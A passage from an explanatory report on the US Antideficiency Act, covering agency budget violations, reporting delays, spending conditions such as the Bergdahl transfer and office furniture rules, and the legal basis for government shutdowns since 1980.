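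Agencies have also failed to report violations that GAO had found. GAO's web page *Antideficiency Act* explains that GAO contacts the agency after such a finding and notifies Congress itself if the agency does not report the violation within a reasonable time. GAO notified Congress itself four times in fiscal year 2020, according to its *Fiscal Year 2020 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2021), and those four violations are not among the year's 13 reports. In a letter reprinted in Tax Notes' *Treasury Needs to Report 2019 Budget Violation, GAO Says* (2020), GAO told Congress that the Treasury had not reported a violation at the Internal Revenue Service, eight months after GAO issued its decision.

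A single missing case can change the totals considerably. Under the Affordable Care Act, the government reimbursed insurers for reducing some patients' costs, although Congress had not appropriated the money. Candreva treats these payments as a multibillion-dollar violation and notes that it was missing from GAO's database. American Action Forum cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $7 billion for 2016 alone, about 70% of the total in Candreva's study. A federal judge ruled that the payments had no appropriation, but did not decide whether they broke the Antideficiency Act. The parties settled in 2017 while an appeal was pending.

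The count also depends on whose reading of the Act an agency follows. GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009), a legal opinion for the Senate Appropriations Committee, notes that fewer breaches of spending conditions are reportable under the Justice Department's reading than under GAO's. Agencies may now leave out GAO findings that they and OMB reject, so the number of reports could fall even if agencies' spending practices don't change.

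Even a complete count of violations would not show how much overspending the Act prevents, because the Act applies across the federal government and there is no comparable group of agencies without it. A comparison with the nineteenth century cannot separate the effect of the criminal penalties from that of the other changes Congress made in 1905. Candreva accepts that nobody can say how often agencies would have overspent without the burden and embarrassment of reporting.

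### Lighter penalties and faster reports

Candreva wants Congress to remove the criminal penalty and consider a minimum size for violations that agencies must report. He argues that most violations are accidents, which the threat of prison cannot easily deter. Possible prosecution also requires investigators to protect the rights of the people involved, which slows the process. He would redirect some of the effort to improper payments, which are payments that the government should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount. These came to $57.2 billion in 2017, and the government recovered less than half of its overpayments between 2014 and 2017.

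Faster reports could also prevent some violations. When an agency has charged the wrong account, a long investigation makes it more likely that the correct account will be empty before anyone fixes the books. Candreva found a few organisations that recognised their own violation only after reading about another organisation's.

Agencies can take years to report a violation. The Agriculture Department exceeded the apportionment for one farm support programme in fiscal year 2017, a violation it valued at $1.54 billion, but did not report it until December 2019. By then it had exceeded the limit for the same programme again, by $1.8 million in fiscal year 2018.

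A minimum dollar amount could leave out promises to cover unlimited losses, because these can appear in the record as violations of zero dollars.

The case for keeping the criminal penalty is that officials may take the Act seriously because of it, even if prosecutors never use it. American Action Forum quotes an Internal Revenue Service employee who mentioned the criminal penalties and said "we take it very seriously". Arnold, in *The Antideficiency Act Answer Book*, a handbook for practitioners, writes that being named in a violation report has ended many promising careers. Arnold's claim is better evidence that the reports deter violations than that the criminal penalty does. One employee's testimony and an instructor's experience are thin evidence for either effect.

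The absence of prosecutions could mean that the threat of prosecution prevents deliberate violations, or that agencies rarely classify a violation as deliberate. Removing the penalty would probably do little harm where violations are accounting mistakes, but it could matter more where a subordinate relies on the penalty to refuse an order to overspend.

It is unclear how much time Congress would save by removing the criminal penalty. The Defense Department's timetable allows nine months for the formal investigation, three for legal review and two for discipline. Without the penalty, the department would still have to establish what happened and who was responsible.

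## Overruns at the National Guard, the Agriculture Department and the Export-Import Bank

An agency can violate the Antideficiency Act even when it has enough money. Agencies reported $6.0 billion in violations in fiscal year 2025, and about 97% of that came from two cases, at the Agriculture Department and the Export-Import Bank. In both cases, the agency had the funds but OMB had not apportioned them. The Army National Guard's overrun was much smaller, but the Guard committed money that Congress had not granted.

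The agencies' letters to GAO add some detail to its unaudited summaries, and records from OMB or an inspector general also cover the two largest cases.

| Agency | Limit exceeded | Amount | When | Report reached GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army National Guard | Appropriation | $102 million | Fiscal years 2021 and 2022 | January 2025 |
| Agriculture Department | Apportionment | $951 million | Fiscal years 2018 to 2024 | January 2025 |
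| Export-Import Bank | Apportionment | $4.884 billion | 26 September 2019 | January 2025 |
| Defense Acquisition University | Appropriation, after it expired | $4.9 million | Fiscal years 2019 to 2022 | August 2025 |
| Board of Veterans Appeals | Appropriation for 2020 | $372,876 | March 2023 to June 2024 | November 2024 |

### The National Guard loses count of its bonuses

The Army National Guard offers bonuses of up to $20,000 for enlisting in hard-to-fill positions. It manages the money for these and its retention bonuses in one central account, part of the appropriation for Guard personnel. Guard units in the states, the territories and the District of Columbia could commit money from that account themselves. According to the Defense Department's letter to GAO, they did so "without being constrained by funding limitations", and headquarters relied on a computer system to track the total.

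The system then went offline for a substantial part of fiscal years 2021 and 2022, and the units kept awarding bonuses. In 2021 the Guard committed $60 million more than its $8.66 billion appropriation, an overrun of 0.69%. In 2022 it exceeded its $9.02 billion appropriation by $42 million, or 0.47%. The same percentages of the River Survey's $100 million grant would be about $690,000 and $470,000. Other personnel costs, which were higher than the Guard had expected, also contributed to the overruns.

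The department did not name the system, but it was almost certainly the Guard Incentive Management System (GIMS), which handles the bonuses. GIMS crashed in 2021 and was out for ten months, according to *Army Guard Revamping How It Doles Out Enlistment Bonuses* (2024), a Military.com article. If the 54 states and territories had shared the 2021 overrun equally, each would have overspent by about $1.1 million, so a unit that saw only its own contracts would have had little reason to notice the overrun.

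Headquarters had an earlier warning in October 2018, when a fire at the Pentagon destroyed most of the GIMS servers. The system came back online on 25 February, according to *Army Guard Incentive Management Program Back Online*, a notice from NGAUS, the National Guard's membership association. Military.com reports a much longer outage of ten months. Winkie (2023) reported for Army Times that the software backup had defects and the restored system worked only on and off, which may explain the difference. The Guard told the states to process payments by hand while the system was down.

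Tracking bonuses by hand produced poor records. Some states used paper files and dry-erase boards, according to *Army National Guard Clearing Yearslong Backlog of Enlistment Bonus Payouts* (2025). Others paid soldiers through the regular payroll, which is not connected to GIMS, so GIMS still listed those soldiers as unpaid. In October 2023 the Guard's data showed 13,000 soldiers waiting for a bonus. A closer look raised the figure to 41,000, and later data put it at about 56,000 for January 2024. A Guard official called the number unreliable, since only about a fifth of the soldiers in the cases examined were eligible. The Guard had overcommitted its appropriation while owing thousands of soldiers money, and the loss of its records contributed to both problems.

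For almost half of fiscal 2022, headquarters had to compare an incomplete count of commitments with a ceiling it did not yet know. OpenOMB's *National Guard Personnel, Army*, a page on a website that republishes apportionments, shows that the account ran on a temporary rate of $8.86 billion a year until Congress enacted the full amount on 15 March 2022.

The central weakness was that units could still award bonuses after the count stopped. The Guard could have suspended new bonuses until it had a reliable total, but this would have hurt recruiting. It could also have given each state a fixed allotment. A state office can add up its own contracts on paper, and if every state stays within its share, the total stays within the limit even when the central system is down. But money may then sit unused in one state while another has to turn recruits away.

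GIMS also shows how a strict control can weaken the records it depends on. The Guard introduced it in 2012 after a fraud scandal in California, where the state's incentives manager went to prison. By 2024, processing a single bonus took four people and 104 clicks, and officials said the safeguards may have been an overcorrection. When the system failed, states found other ways to pay soldiers, which left the central record less complete.

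The Defense Department held one official responsible, the former assistant director for personnel and talent management, who had not put better controls in place when the system failed. The Guard's director counselled him verbally. By the time of the letter, he was a senior adviser on military personnel in the office of an assistant secretary of the Army.

The Guard has since moved its data to a cloud service with a backup at another site and restricted the states' ability to create bonuses outside GIMS. It also made fewer soldiers eligible and began reviewing commitments every month. *A Week After Suspending Reenlistment Bonuses, Army National Guard Says It Found* (2024) reports that the Guard restarted the bonuses in March 2024, a week after suspending them because planners had miscalculated the funding. Its forecasts were evidently still poor, but this time it stopped making commitments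 while it looked for the money.

The press reports support the department's account of the outage, but the $102 million figure comes from the department's own books. In its financial report for 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, said it could not provide assurance that its controls over financial reporting were effective. It listed 69 material weaknesses, flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go uncorrected.

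### Having money without permission to commit it

On 1 October the River Survey has a $100 million appropriation, but OMB has not yet apportioned any of it. If the director signs the $15 million boat contract that day, the whole $15 million is a violation, even though the appropriation is large enough to cover it. The same rule applies to money that an agency earns and is allowed to keep.

The Agriculture Department's central offices broke this rule for years. Besides their regular appropriations, they receive reimbursements, which the law treats as appropriations that OMB must apportion. From fiscal year 2018, the finance office omitted the expected reimbursements from its annual requests to OMB, along with a footnote that had previously let the apportionment rise without further approval. OpenOMB's *Office of the Chief Information Officer and 22 other accounts* shows a similar footnote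 from 2025, which allows increases of up to 2% for reimbursements and certain other items.

Without the estimates or the footnote, the offices had no permission to commit this income, but they committed and spent $951 million of it across 14 accounts. They included the offices of the general counsel, the budget staff and the chief financial officer, which were best placed to catch the mistake. In its 2024 financial report, USDA explained that the error had carried over from year to year until "a more diligent review" that year.

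The offices could have recorded every receipt and payment correctly and still broken the Act, because the mistake was in the request to OMB. OMB worked from the department's requests, and its involvement did not reveal the missing income for six years.

The department's inspector general also relied partly on the department's own account. USDA OIG's November 2024 audit report, *USDA's Consolidated Financial Statements for Fiscal Years 2024 and 2023* (2024), took its count of three confirmed and nine potential violations from the department's financial report. The financial report listed the unapportioned receipts as a potential violation, with no dollar amount. It also listed $9.9 billion of land rental contracts, about as much as all the violations in Candreva's study combined, for which the department had recorded only one year's cost. The department's lawyers had decided that this error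 was not a violation but had referred it to GAO.

The auditors did challenge other entries. They could not confirm that more than $9 billion of food assistance obligations in 2024, and more than $11 billion in 2023, were proper charges to those years' appropriations. An auditor can ask for evidence behind a recorded obligation, but a line missing from a request to OMB is harder to notice.

On 19 December 2024, OMB stated in an order that a legal review had found violations in the department's contracts from fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Some of those contracts still had unpaid bills, and paying them without an apportionment would have broken the Act again. OMB therefore apportioned the unpaid amounts "solely to liquidate such over-obligations" and told the department to send a draft violation notice within ten days. OMB had little choice about allowing the payments because the government already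 owed the money. This resembled a coercive deficiency, except that OMB was under pressure instead of Congress.

The department's report reached GAO 29 days after the order. OMB's order confirms the violation but does not state a total, so the $951 million figure is the department's own. The department held two finance officials responsible. Both had left, and it decided no discipline was warranted. It introduced mandatory training and new procedures. The Act already required it to have a system of fund controls, which it planned to "reestablish" in 2025.

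### A $5 billion loan approved five days too soon

The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) is a federal agency that finances purchases of American exports. On 26 September 2019 its board approved a $5 billion loan for a liquefied natural gas facility in Mozambique, and the bank recorded the obligation that day. It had enough authority to borrow the money from the Treasury, but its apportionment fell $4.884 billion short.

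The bank had planned to approve the loan in fiscal year 2020 and to request the apportionment for that year. The board's vote was then moved up to five days before the fiscal year began, but the bank did not get a larger apportionment in time. Its accounts correctly showed a $5 billion obligation, and the staff could have compared that figure with the apportionment before the vote. The bank has since added a statement to the board's papers confirming that OMB has apportioned enough money for the loan under consideration.

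The bank had also failed to request an apportionment for the loan's negative subsidy. A negative subsidy is the profit the government expects to make on a loan, and the bank must transfer it to a separate account. The bank had made the same mistake with every earlier transfer of this kind.

By August 2024 the bank had paid out nothing on the loan, so the violation had not yet cost the government any money. The bank found no knowing or willful intent, took no disciplinary action, and named no responsible official in its letter to GAO.

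The bank identified the violation in fiscal year 2021 and sent OMB draft letters reporting it on 8 September 2021, along with a legal opinion from its general counsel. Two years later OMB still had not cleared the letters. The bank's inspector general made the delay public in *EXIM Has Not Fully Complied with Antideficiency Act Reporting Requirements* (2023). Bank officials told the inspector general that they had stayed in touch with OMB, but they could not document the conversations. They also said that their contact at OMB had changed several times.

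After reading a draft of the alert, the bank's managers said they were investigating whether a violation had occurred, although the general counsel had already concluded that one had. The bank's final letter is dated 8 August 2024 but did not reach GAO until 22 January 2025, more than five years after the vote. Eight days later, EXIM OIG closed its recommendation on reporting. The alert probably helped to revive the case, but the inspector general could only recommend that the bank report the violation.

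Five of the nine reports for fiscal year 2025 reached GAO between 15 and 22 January 2025, around the change of president on 20 January. Officials may have been clearing old cases before they left. If so, the political calendar partly determined when Congress learned of a violation.

### How much an apportionment breach matters

These violations can look like paperwork errors, because the money was available and OMB would probably have released it if the agencies had asked. OMB can raise an apportionment during the year without a vote in Congress. OpenOMB's *Export-Import Bank Direct Loan Financing Account* shows that in fiscal year 2026 OMB raised the amount for direct loans from $13.2 billion to $22.9 billion in a single revision. A limit that can rise by almost three quarters in one step does little to cap the agency's total lending.

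OMB can also change what counts toward the limit. An earlier version of the same apportionment noted that the board was expected to approve adding up to $8.2 billion of interest to its loans over 15 years. According to a footnote in the revised version, such interest does not need to be apportioned. Anyone who compared only the two totals would miss this change.

The case for taking the breaches seriously is that apportionment gives OMB a chance to object before an agency commits the money. The Mozambique loan was large enough that OMB might have wanted to examine it or impose conditions. After the board's vote, OMB could only approve or dispute a commitment the bank had already made. Apportionment is a weaker check than one by Congress, but OMB is still outside the agency that wants to spend.

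An apportionment can also show that a cost is rising above plan, though the agency may not notice straight away. Interest rates rose in early 2022, and on 23 March the Commodity Credit Corporation, which finances federal farm programmes, used up its $19 million apportionment for interest. It kept borrowing and repaying interest for another 55 days, until it noticed the shortfall on 17 May and suspended its borrowing. OMB approved a new apportionment three days later.

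The same corporation may have exceeded another apportionment in September 2024. Its estimate for two farm support programmes rose sharply, and it committed about $746 million more than it had requested from OMB. The programmes draw on borrowing authority with no fixed dollar ceiling, so without the apportionment the increase would probably not have shown up as a breach of any limit. The department listed this as a potential violation and referred it to its lawyers.

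### Parked money and back pay

The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Defense Department's purchasing staff, needed repairs to its headquarters buildings. It hired UNICOR, the federal prison industries company, to arrange the work and transferred current-year money to it for repairs not yet specified. The university let UNICOR hold the money until there were projects to spend it on. By then the appropriations had expired, and the new contracts broke the bona fide needs rule. The university could have corrected the error with money from the right years, but it did not have enough left, so it violated the Antideficiency Act by $4.9 million.

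A check of the university's total spending against its total grant could have missed this problem, because money held by UNICOR could look committed even though no one had decided what to buy. To find the error, someone had to check what each open order was for and when the need arose. The university has since introduced regular reviews of its unpaid obligations and put its budget and finance officer in charge of the whole process.

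The department held four officials responsible, including the university's chief financial officer. The two at the university had retired and faced no discipline. The other two worked for UNICOR, part of the Justice Department, which declined to say whether it had disciplined them. The university could not discipline another agency's staff, and it could not tell Congress in its report what had happened to them.

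The Board of Veterans Appeals, which decides appeals over veterans' benefits, exceeded its limit because orders and a settlement in personnel cases required it to give employees back pay. It had to charge some of that pay to its 2020 appropriation. Between March 2023 and June 2024, the Defense Department's payroll service made three such payments, totaling $372,876, before the Department of Veterans Affairs had checked whether enough money remained. The full amount was over the limit.

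The check on available funds came too late to stop the payments. The payroll service had an order to pay, but the budget staff were the ones who knew how much money remained. Veterans Affairs held the board's budget chief responsible, but that person had already left. Settlement lawyers must now identify the source of the money before they sign, and the budget staff keep a list of pending cases that could lead to back pay.

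The board also now sets aside $1 million at the end of each fiscal year for future back pay, so a modest, unforeseen order will no longer push an old account over its limit. If no claims arrive, the board will have given up $1 million it could have spent on its work.

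## Office furniture, prisoner transfers and other breaches of spending conditions

An agency can violate the Antideficiency Act even with money that Congress has appropriated and OMB has apportioned. The River Survey signed its $15 million boat contract in the first quarter, when OMB had released $30 million. Suppose Congress had barred the Survey from buying boats without notifying the appropriations committees 30 days beforehand, and the director signed without notifying them. Then no money was available for boats, so the whole $15 million is a violation, even though the Survey finished the year within its $100 million grant.

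A clause like this is a spending condition. It forbids a use that the grant would otherwise cover, or delays it until the agency has taken some step. The Purpose Statute would not have stopped the contract, because boats are a necessary expense of surveying rivers.

Congress can also put a smaller cap on one use of the money. *Applicability of the Antideficiency Act to a Violation of a Condition* (2001), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, discusses a cap on overtime. The immigration service had $1.1 billion for the Border Patrol and other programmes in fiscal year 2000, but could not pay any employee more than $30,000 in overtime that calendar year. Paying one employee more than that would generally violate the Act, no matter how much of the $1.1 billion was left.

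An agency that charges the wrong account can sometimes correct the error by moving the charge to the right one, but when a condition covers all of the agency's funds, moving the charge can't cure the breach.

### A dining set for the Housing Secretary

In its appropriations for 2016 and 2017, Congress barred agencies from spending more than $5,000 to furnish or redecorate a presidential appointee's office without first notifying the appropriations committees. GAO's *U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2019) applies this rule to three purchases for the Housing Secretary's suite. The department spent $4,160.81 on wooden blinds in March and April 2017, $8,812.84 on a dishwasher and water treatment system in November, and $31,561 on a dining set in December. It did not notify the committees before any of these purchases.

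The blinds were lawful because they cost less than $5,000. But the threshold applies to everything an agency buys for the office during the appointee's term, so the blinds left only $839.19 that could be spent without advance notice. The dishwasher cost more than that, and every later purchase, however small, would also need advance notice.

The dishwasher and the dining set both replaced damaged items, and the department's administrative staff had historically assumed that replacements didn't count. GAO found no exception for replacements in the text. It also concluded that installing a dishwasher counts as furnishing an office, following its 2018 decision on a privacy booth for the head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

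The dining-set contract ended in March 2018 at no cost to the government, but the violation had already occurred when the department signed it. The department agreed that both purchases had required notice and that it should report the violation. It said it had lacked written procedures, and it now requires two of its offices to approve such purchases in advance.

The rule required notice but not consent, so the department could have lawfully bought the same furniture after sending a letter. The rule probably works mainly by making officials consider how a $31,561 dining set will look to the committees that fund them.

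### Five detainees and thirty days

On 31 May 2014 the United States sent five detainees from Guantanamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban. The Defense Department committed $988,400 of army operating money to the transfer. Its appropriations act barred it from using the money to transfer a detainee unless it complied with section 1035 of a separate defence law, which required 30 days' notice to eight congressional committees. The department's letters to the committees were dated the day of the transfer.

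GAO's *Department of Defense* (2014) concludes that the department had no money available for the prisoner transfer and therefore violated the Antideficiency Act by at least $988,400. GAO reached a similar conclusion in 2010 about the Secret Service, which had moved $5.1 million between programmes before giving the notice required for amounts above $5 million.

The department argued that section 1035 allowed a transfer once the Secretary of Defense had determined that it served national security and that steps to reduce the risk from the detainees were in place. The Secretary had made that determination, and the department maintained that late notice did not make the transfer unlawful. GAO replied that the appropriations act required compliance with all of section 1035, and that the department's reading would make the notice requirement meaningless.

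The department also raised a constitutional defence, arguing that giving notice would have interfered with the President's duties to protect Americans abroad and members of the armed forces, and that Congress could not impose an unconstitutional requirement by making it a condition of funding. When President Obama signed the defence law in December 2013, he had said that section 1035 would violate the separation of powers in certain circumstances, because the executive had to be able to act swiftly in negotiations over detainees.

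Susan Rice, the national security adviser, defended the exchange by citing the danger of losing Bergdahl and said the administration had already briefed Congress on a possible exchange, according to UPI (2014). The Spokesman-Review's *GAO lawyer* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman saying that the Justice Department also considered the recovery lawful. Senator Thad Cochran, one of the senators who had asked for GAO's opinion, objected that a president could not ignore laws he had signed.

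The earlier briefings only weakly answer the statutory complaint, because the law required a detailed statement of the reasons for the particular transfer. The constitutional argument is more serious, because a 30-day wait could ruin a hostage negotiation. But that alone does not explain why the committees could not have had even a few days' notice.

GAO declined to decide whether the condition was constitutional, saying that this was not its role and that it presumes enacted laws to be valid. A detainee had challenged section 1035 in court, but the judge ruled that he lacked standing to sue and so did not decide the question.

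The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had left room for such a case in its 2001 opinion by excluding conditions that interfere with another branch's constitutional functions. It cited a Supreme Court justice's remark that Congress may not impair the President's pardon power by denying him money for pen and paper. Some such limit seems necessary, or Congress could take over any presidential power by attaching conditions to its funding. But if the President alone decides where the limit lies, a condition restrains him only when he accepts it.

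### Three smaller cases from fiscal year 2025

Three of the nine violation reports that GAO received in fiscal year 2025 concerned spending conditions. Together they involved about $3.1 million, or 0.05% of the total agencies reported that year.

The National Science Foundation broke the same $5,000 rule as the housing department. During the pandemic, its staff spent $38,666.73 over fiscal years 2020 to 2022 on equipment for remote communication and other upgrades for the director's office. The foundation did not notify Congress in advance. It has since written a procedure that defines which purchases count as office improvements.

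The Labor Department moved $498,095 to a grant programme that helps women enter apprenticeships and occupations where few women work. Its appropriations act required it to consult the committees 15 days before increasing a programme by $500,000 or 10%, whichever was less, and to notify them in writing 10 days before. The transfer was $1,905 below the dollar limit but more than 10% of the programme's funding. The department moved the money on 25 September 2017, five days before the fiscal year ended, when it was too late to complete those steps and still make the transfer that year.

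The Agriculture Department signed a $2,556,031 contract for software and devices to track its conservation service's vehicles. Under its appropriations act, information technology projects over $25,000 needed written approval from the department's chief information officer. Staff processed the purchase as a project that did not involve information technology, so the chief information officer never approved it. According to GAO, the department identified the problem at the end of 2023, more than two years after signing the contract. The department held the contracting officer responsible, but that person had left.

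This condition required approval from one of the department's own officials, and the department did not have to tell Congress anything. Because the requirement was in a statute, the department could not waive it to save time.

### Which laws count

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded only in 2001 that breaking a condition in the law that supplied the money violates the Act, and it called the question difficult. The Act forbids obligations above the amount "available in an appropriation", and "available" could mean either unspent or legally usable. The office chose "legally usable", partly because members of Congress had complained in 1905 about a Navy official who used ship maintenance money to fit guns with two sights when Congress had authorised only one.

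A federal court had taken the opposite view in 1984, after the Defense Department bought food produced in Canada despite a "buy American" clause. The court found no violation of the Antideficiency Act because there was no evidence that the department had spent more than Congress appropriated for the meals. The Office of Legal Counsel rejected this ruling, saying the court had not explained it, and GAO has also criticised it.

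The two offices disagree about conditions in laws other than appropriations. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Use of Appropriated Funds to Provide Light Refreshments to Non-Federal Participants* (2007) answers the Environmental Protection Agency's question about serving coffee and bagels to outside guests at its conferences. A permanent law bars agencies from paying for such guests' food at meetings unless another law specifically allows it. The Office concluded that paying for the refreshments would be unlawful but would not violate the Antideficiency Act, because the ban was not "in an appropriation".

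It argued that those words would have no clear purpose if every law on spending counted. In its view, an appropriation is the legislation that grants the money, so only limits in that legislation affect how much is available. The Act also carries criminal penalties, and courts resolve any remaining doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused.

In its 2009 opinion, GAO replied that the disputed words mean money that Congress has provided for a lawful purpose, so no money is available for a use that any law forbids. GAO cited decisions going back to 1907, as well as *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), in which the Supreme Court wrote that an official who paid a disability pension despite a statutory bar would risk prosecution under the Antideficiency Act. That bar was not in an appropriations act, but the Court did not have to settle the Antideficiency Act's scope to decide the case.

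On the Justice Department's reading of the Antideficiency Act, Congress can weaken the enforcement of a spending ban by making it permanent. GAO gives the example of a ban on Defense Department propaganda. Congress used to include the ban in the department's appropriations act every year, and in October 2008 it enacted an almost identical ban as permanent law. Suppose the department spends $1 million on a forbidden campaign. Under the yearly ban, GAO and the Justice Department would agree that the department must report the violation to Congress and that the officials responsible face discipline and possible prosecution. If only the permanent ban applies, the spending is still unlawful, but on the Justice Department's reading the Act's penalties and reporting duty do not apply.

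The disagreement may also affect the furniture rule. Congress includes the rule in the annual act for financial services and general government, but the housing department and the National Science Foundation get their money from other annual acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that, in the Justice Department's view, breaking a government-wide condition does not violate the Antideficiency Act if the money came from an act other than the one containing the condition.

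| Case | What the condition required | Amount in breach | Was the condition in the act that supplied the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing Secretary's office | Notice to Congress above $5,000 | $40,374 | No |
| Science foundation director's office | Notice to Congress above $5,000 | $38,667 | No |
| Detainee transfer | 30 days' notice to Congress | $988,400 | Yes, by reference to another law |
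| Labor Department grants | Notice to Congress above $500,000 or 10% | $498,095 | Yes |
| Vehicle tracking | Written approval above $25,000 | $2,556,031 | Yes |

The two cases marked "No" in the table are not clear-cut. Congress often passes several annual acts together as one law, and GAO complained that the Justice Department had not defined precisely what counts as "in an appropriation". The housing department agreed that it should report its violation, and the science foundation did report its own. But another agency could rely on the Justice Department's reading and not report a similar purchase.

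Congress can avoid the problem because, as the Office of Legal Counsel noted, an appropriation can incorporate a restriction from another law by reference. The detainee rule worked this way. On the Justice Department's reading, the exchange would not have violated the Antideficiency Act if Congress had put the 30-day requirement only in the separate defence law. But Congress would have to include such a reference for each general restriction it wanted the Act to enforce.

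The Justice Department has the better argument where someone could go to prison, because a contracting officer cannot be expected to know every law that restricts spending, but GAO is more persuasive about reporting, since Congress has the same reason to learn of a breach whichever law contains the restriction. However, the same statutory words determine both criminal liability and the duty to report, and the Office of Legal Counsel points out that courts must interpret them consistently.

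### Controlling what the money does

A ceiling on total spending would not have stopped any of these transactions. By attaching conditions to a grant, a legislature can forbid a particular use, give itself time to object or require a named official's approval, without dividing the grant into many small accounts.

But the agency has to recognise that a condition applies, and the accounts may not show that it does. The housing department's staff thought replacements were exempt, and the Agriculture Department's staff did not treat tracking devices as information technology. A correct record of the price would not have revealed either mistake. The furniture rule also requires someone to keep a running total for as long as the appointee holds office.

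Small violations can take a lot of work to resolve. The science foundation's violation, over $38,667 of equipment, required the same formal report as the Export-Import Bank's $4.884 billion violation. The Labor Department's report reached GAO seven years after the transfer, and the department could not identify anyone responsible. In 2001 the Office of Legal Counsel left open a possible exception for inadvertent or negligible violations, and noted GAO's earlier suggestion that an unauthorised long-distance call need not count as a violation.

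Candreva suggests Congress consider a minimum dollar amount for reports, which would remove many of the trivial cases. But a transaction's cost can be a poor guide to why Congress restricted it. The detainee transfer cost less than $1 million, and the senators who complained were concerned about national security and the President's disregard of the law.

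## Government shutdowns: spending when no appropriation exists

A lapse in appropriations leaves an agency with no money for any new commitment that its expired appropriation used to cover, whereas a spending condition can leave it with no money for one purpose. On 1 October the River Survey's $100 million appropriation expires. If Congress has enacted neither a new appropriation nor a temporary one, the Survey's ceiling for new commitments falls to zero, even though nobody in Congress voted to close the agency. The Survey may still use the expired money to pay the $34 million it owes from last year. But its staff earn about $110,000 a day, and every day they work during the lapse adds to a debt that no appropriation covers.

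For most of the Antideficiency Act's history, agencies stayed open when their appropriations lapsed. They began to close in 1980, after two legal opinions interpreted the Act as requiring them to shut down, although Congress had not changed its wording.

### How agencies worked through lapses before 1980

According to GAO's *Funding Gaps Jeopardize Federal Government Operations* (1981), Congress had passed 85% of agencies' appropriations bills late over the previous 20 years. It usually covered the delays with continuing resolutions, but these were sometimes late too. Between fiscal years 1962 and 1981 there were 32 funding gaps, totalling 291 days.

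During a funding gap, managers postponed hiring, travel and new contracts, but staff kept coming to work. The managers believed that Congress did not want them to close their agencies. Once Congress had appropriated the money, it approved the commitments they had made during the gap, which encouraged this belief.

GAO did the same when its own appropriation lapsed in October 1979. It told employees in an internal memo that Congress did not intend GAO to close, and it limited new commitments to those essential for daily operations. The chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee had the memo printed in the Congressional Record as a guide for other agencies.

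Funding gaps caused harm even when agencies stayed open. In the 11-day gap of October 1979, about 1.1 million federal employees received their pay late or in two parts. Issuing the extra paychecks cost about $1 million, a rough figure because GAO relied partly on agencies' estimates and did not verify them. Around 100,000 veterans' education payments arrived seven to nine days late, and a food programme for pregnant women, nursing mothers and small children shut down in two states.

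### The two opinions of 1980

In early 1980 the chair of a House subcommittee asked the Comptroller General whether employees could lawfully work during a lapse in appropriations. GAO's *Interpretation of a Section of U.S.C. in the Antideficiency Act* (1980) summarises his answer, which was that they could not. A supervisor who lets someone work commits the government to pay for that work, and breaks the Act if Congress has not appropriated the money. This is true even if the employee is willing to work unpaid, unless they have agreed in writing that they never expect payment. An agency head could therefore comply only by suspending operations and telling the staff to stay at home.

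The Comptroller General believed that Congress expected agencies to keep operating during a funding gap, even though he thought that doing so violated the Antideficiency Act.

Less than two months later, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti told President Carter that these conclusions were inconsistent. In the Department of Justice's *Applicability of the Antideficiency Act Upon a Lapse in an Agency's Appropriation* (1980), he reasoned that supervisors could not be violating the Act by keeping their agencies open if Congress had implicitly authorised those agencies to stay open.

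Civiletti found no support for an exception in the Act's history. Congress had amended the Act seven times. From 1905 to 1950 it let agency heads waive their apportionments, but it never let them waive the ban on committing money without an appropriation. An implied exception would also defeat the Act's purpose, which was to let Congress decide how much the government spends and on what.

He concluded from Congress's habit of approving commitments afterwards that the agencies had lacked legal authority when they made them. Contractors could probably enforce their claims in court without this approval, he reasoned, so its only effect was to supply the missing authority.

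Civiletti concluded that an agency without an appropriation could commit only the small amounts it needed to close in an orderly way. He promised to enforce the Act's criminal penalties in future cases, but not against officials who had kept their agencies open in the past, because the law had been uncertain and Congress had approved what they did.

His reading fits the words of the Act better than the old practice did, though it fits the original problem of coercive deficiencies less well. An agency in a lapse may have managed its money perfectly and have none because Congress and the President have not agreed on a law. But the alternative was to let each agency guess what Congress would later approve, and an agency that wants to stay open is a poor judge of that.

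Congress seems to have accepted the strict reading. When appropriations lapsed for 16 hours on 1 October 1980, Congress approved only the commitments agencies had made to protect life or property or to shut down in an orderly way. On 1 May that year, the Federal Trade Commission had become the first agency to close over a budget dispute, after a lapse of less than a day.

### What may continue during a lapse

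The 1980 opinion dealt with a single agency that had claimed no emergency duties beyond protecting its own property. Civiletti's *Authority for the Continuance of Government Functions During a Temporary Lapse* (Department of Justice, 1981) covered a government-wide lapse. Agencies still use its framework, asking three questions about each activity.

When appropriations lapse, an agency first checks whether it has other money. Multi-year appropriations, permanent appropriations and some fee income can remain available during a lapse. The agency may use these funds if the expense fits their purpose, and it calls the activities they pay for "exempt".

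If no appropriation is available, the agency asks whether a law authorises it to make the commitment anyway. Very few laws do so expressly. One lets the Defense Department contract for food, clothing, fuel and medical supplies before it has enough money to pay for them. The Justice Department also accepts implied authority, but only if it follows necessarily from a specific duty or power, not from a broad mission. The President's constitutional powers, such as the pardon power, can also supply authority.

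Civiletti relied on implied authority to keep Social Security payments going. The benefits have a permanent appropriation, but the staff who process them depend on annual appropriations. He inferred that Congress wanted the staff to keep working, since it had left the benefits funded and given no sign that payments should stop.

GAO has not objected to this long-standing practice, but it has resisted extending the argument. In 2019 it decided that the Internal Revenue Service could not use annually funded staff to issue tax refunds during a lapse, even though the refunds themselves had a permanent appropriation. The Congressional Research Service points out that when Congress has not addressed the question, the Justice Department generally infers that the work may continue, while GAO infers that it must stop.

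The last question is whether stopping the work would endanger life or property. Under the 1981 test, the work must have a "reasonable and articulable connection" to safety or the protection of property, and there must be some reasonable likelihood that delay would compromise one of them. The current test also requires the harm to be significant and the threat imminent. GAO counts only property that the government owns or is responsible for. For example, an agency may fight a fire on federal land or check its mail for bankruptcy notices about property pledged to it as collateral.

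Suppose the River Survey also has $2 million of multi-year money for repairing gauges. Applying the three questions to its work during a lapse would give the following results.

| Activity | May it continue? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing gauges with the multi-year money | Yes | The money has not expired and covers repairs |
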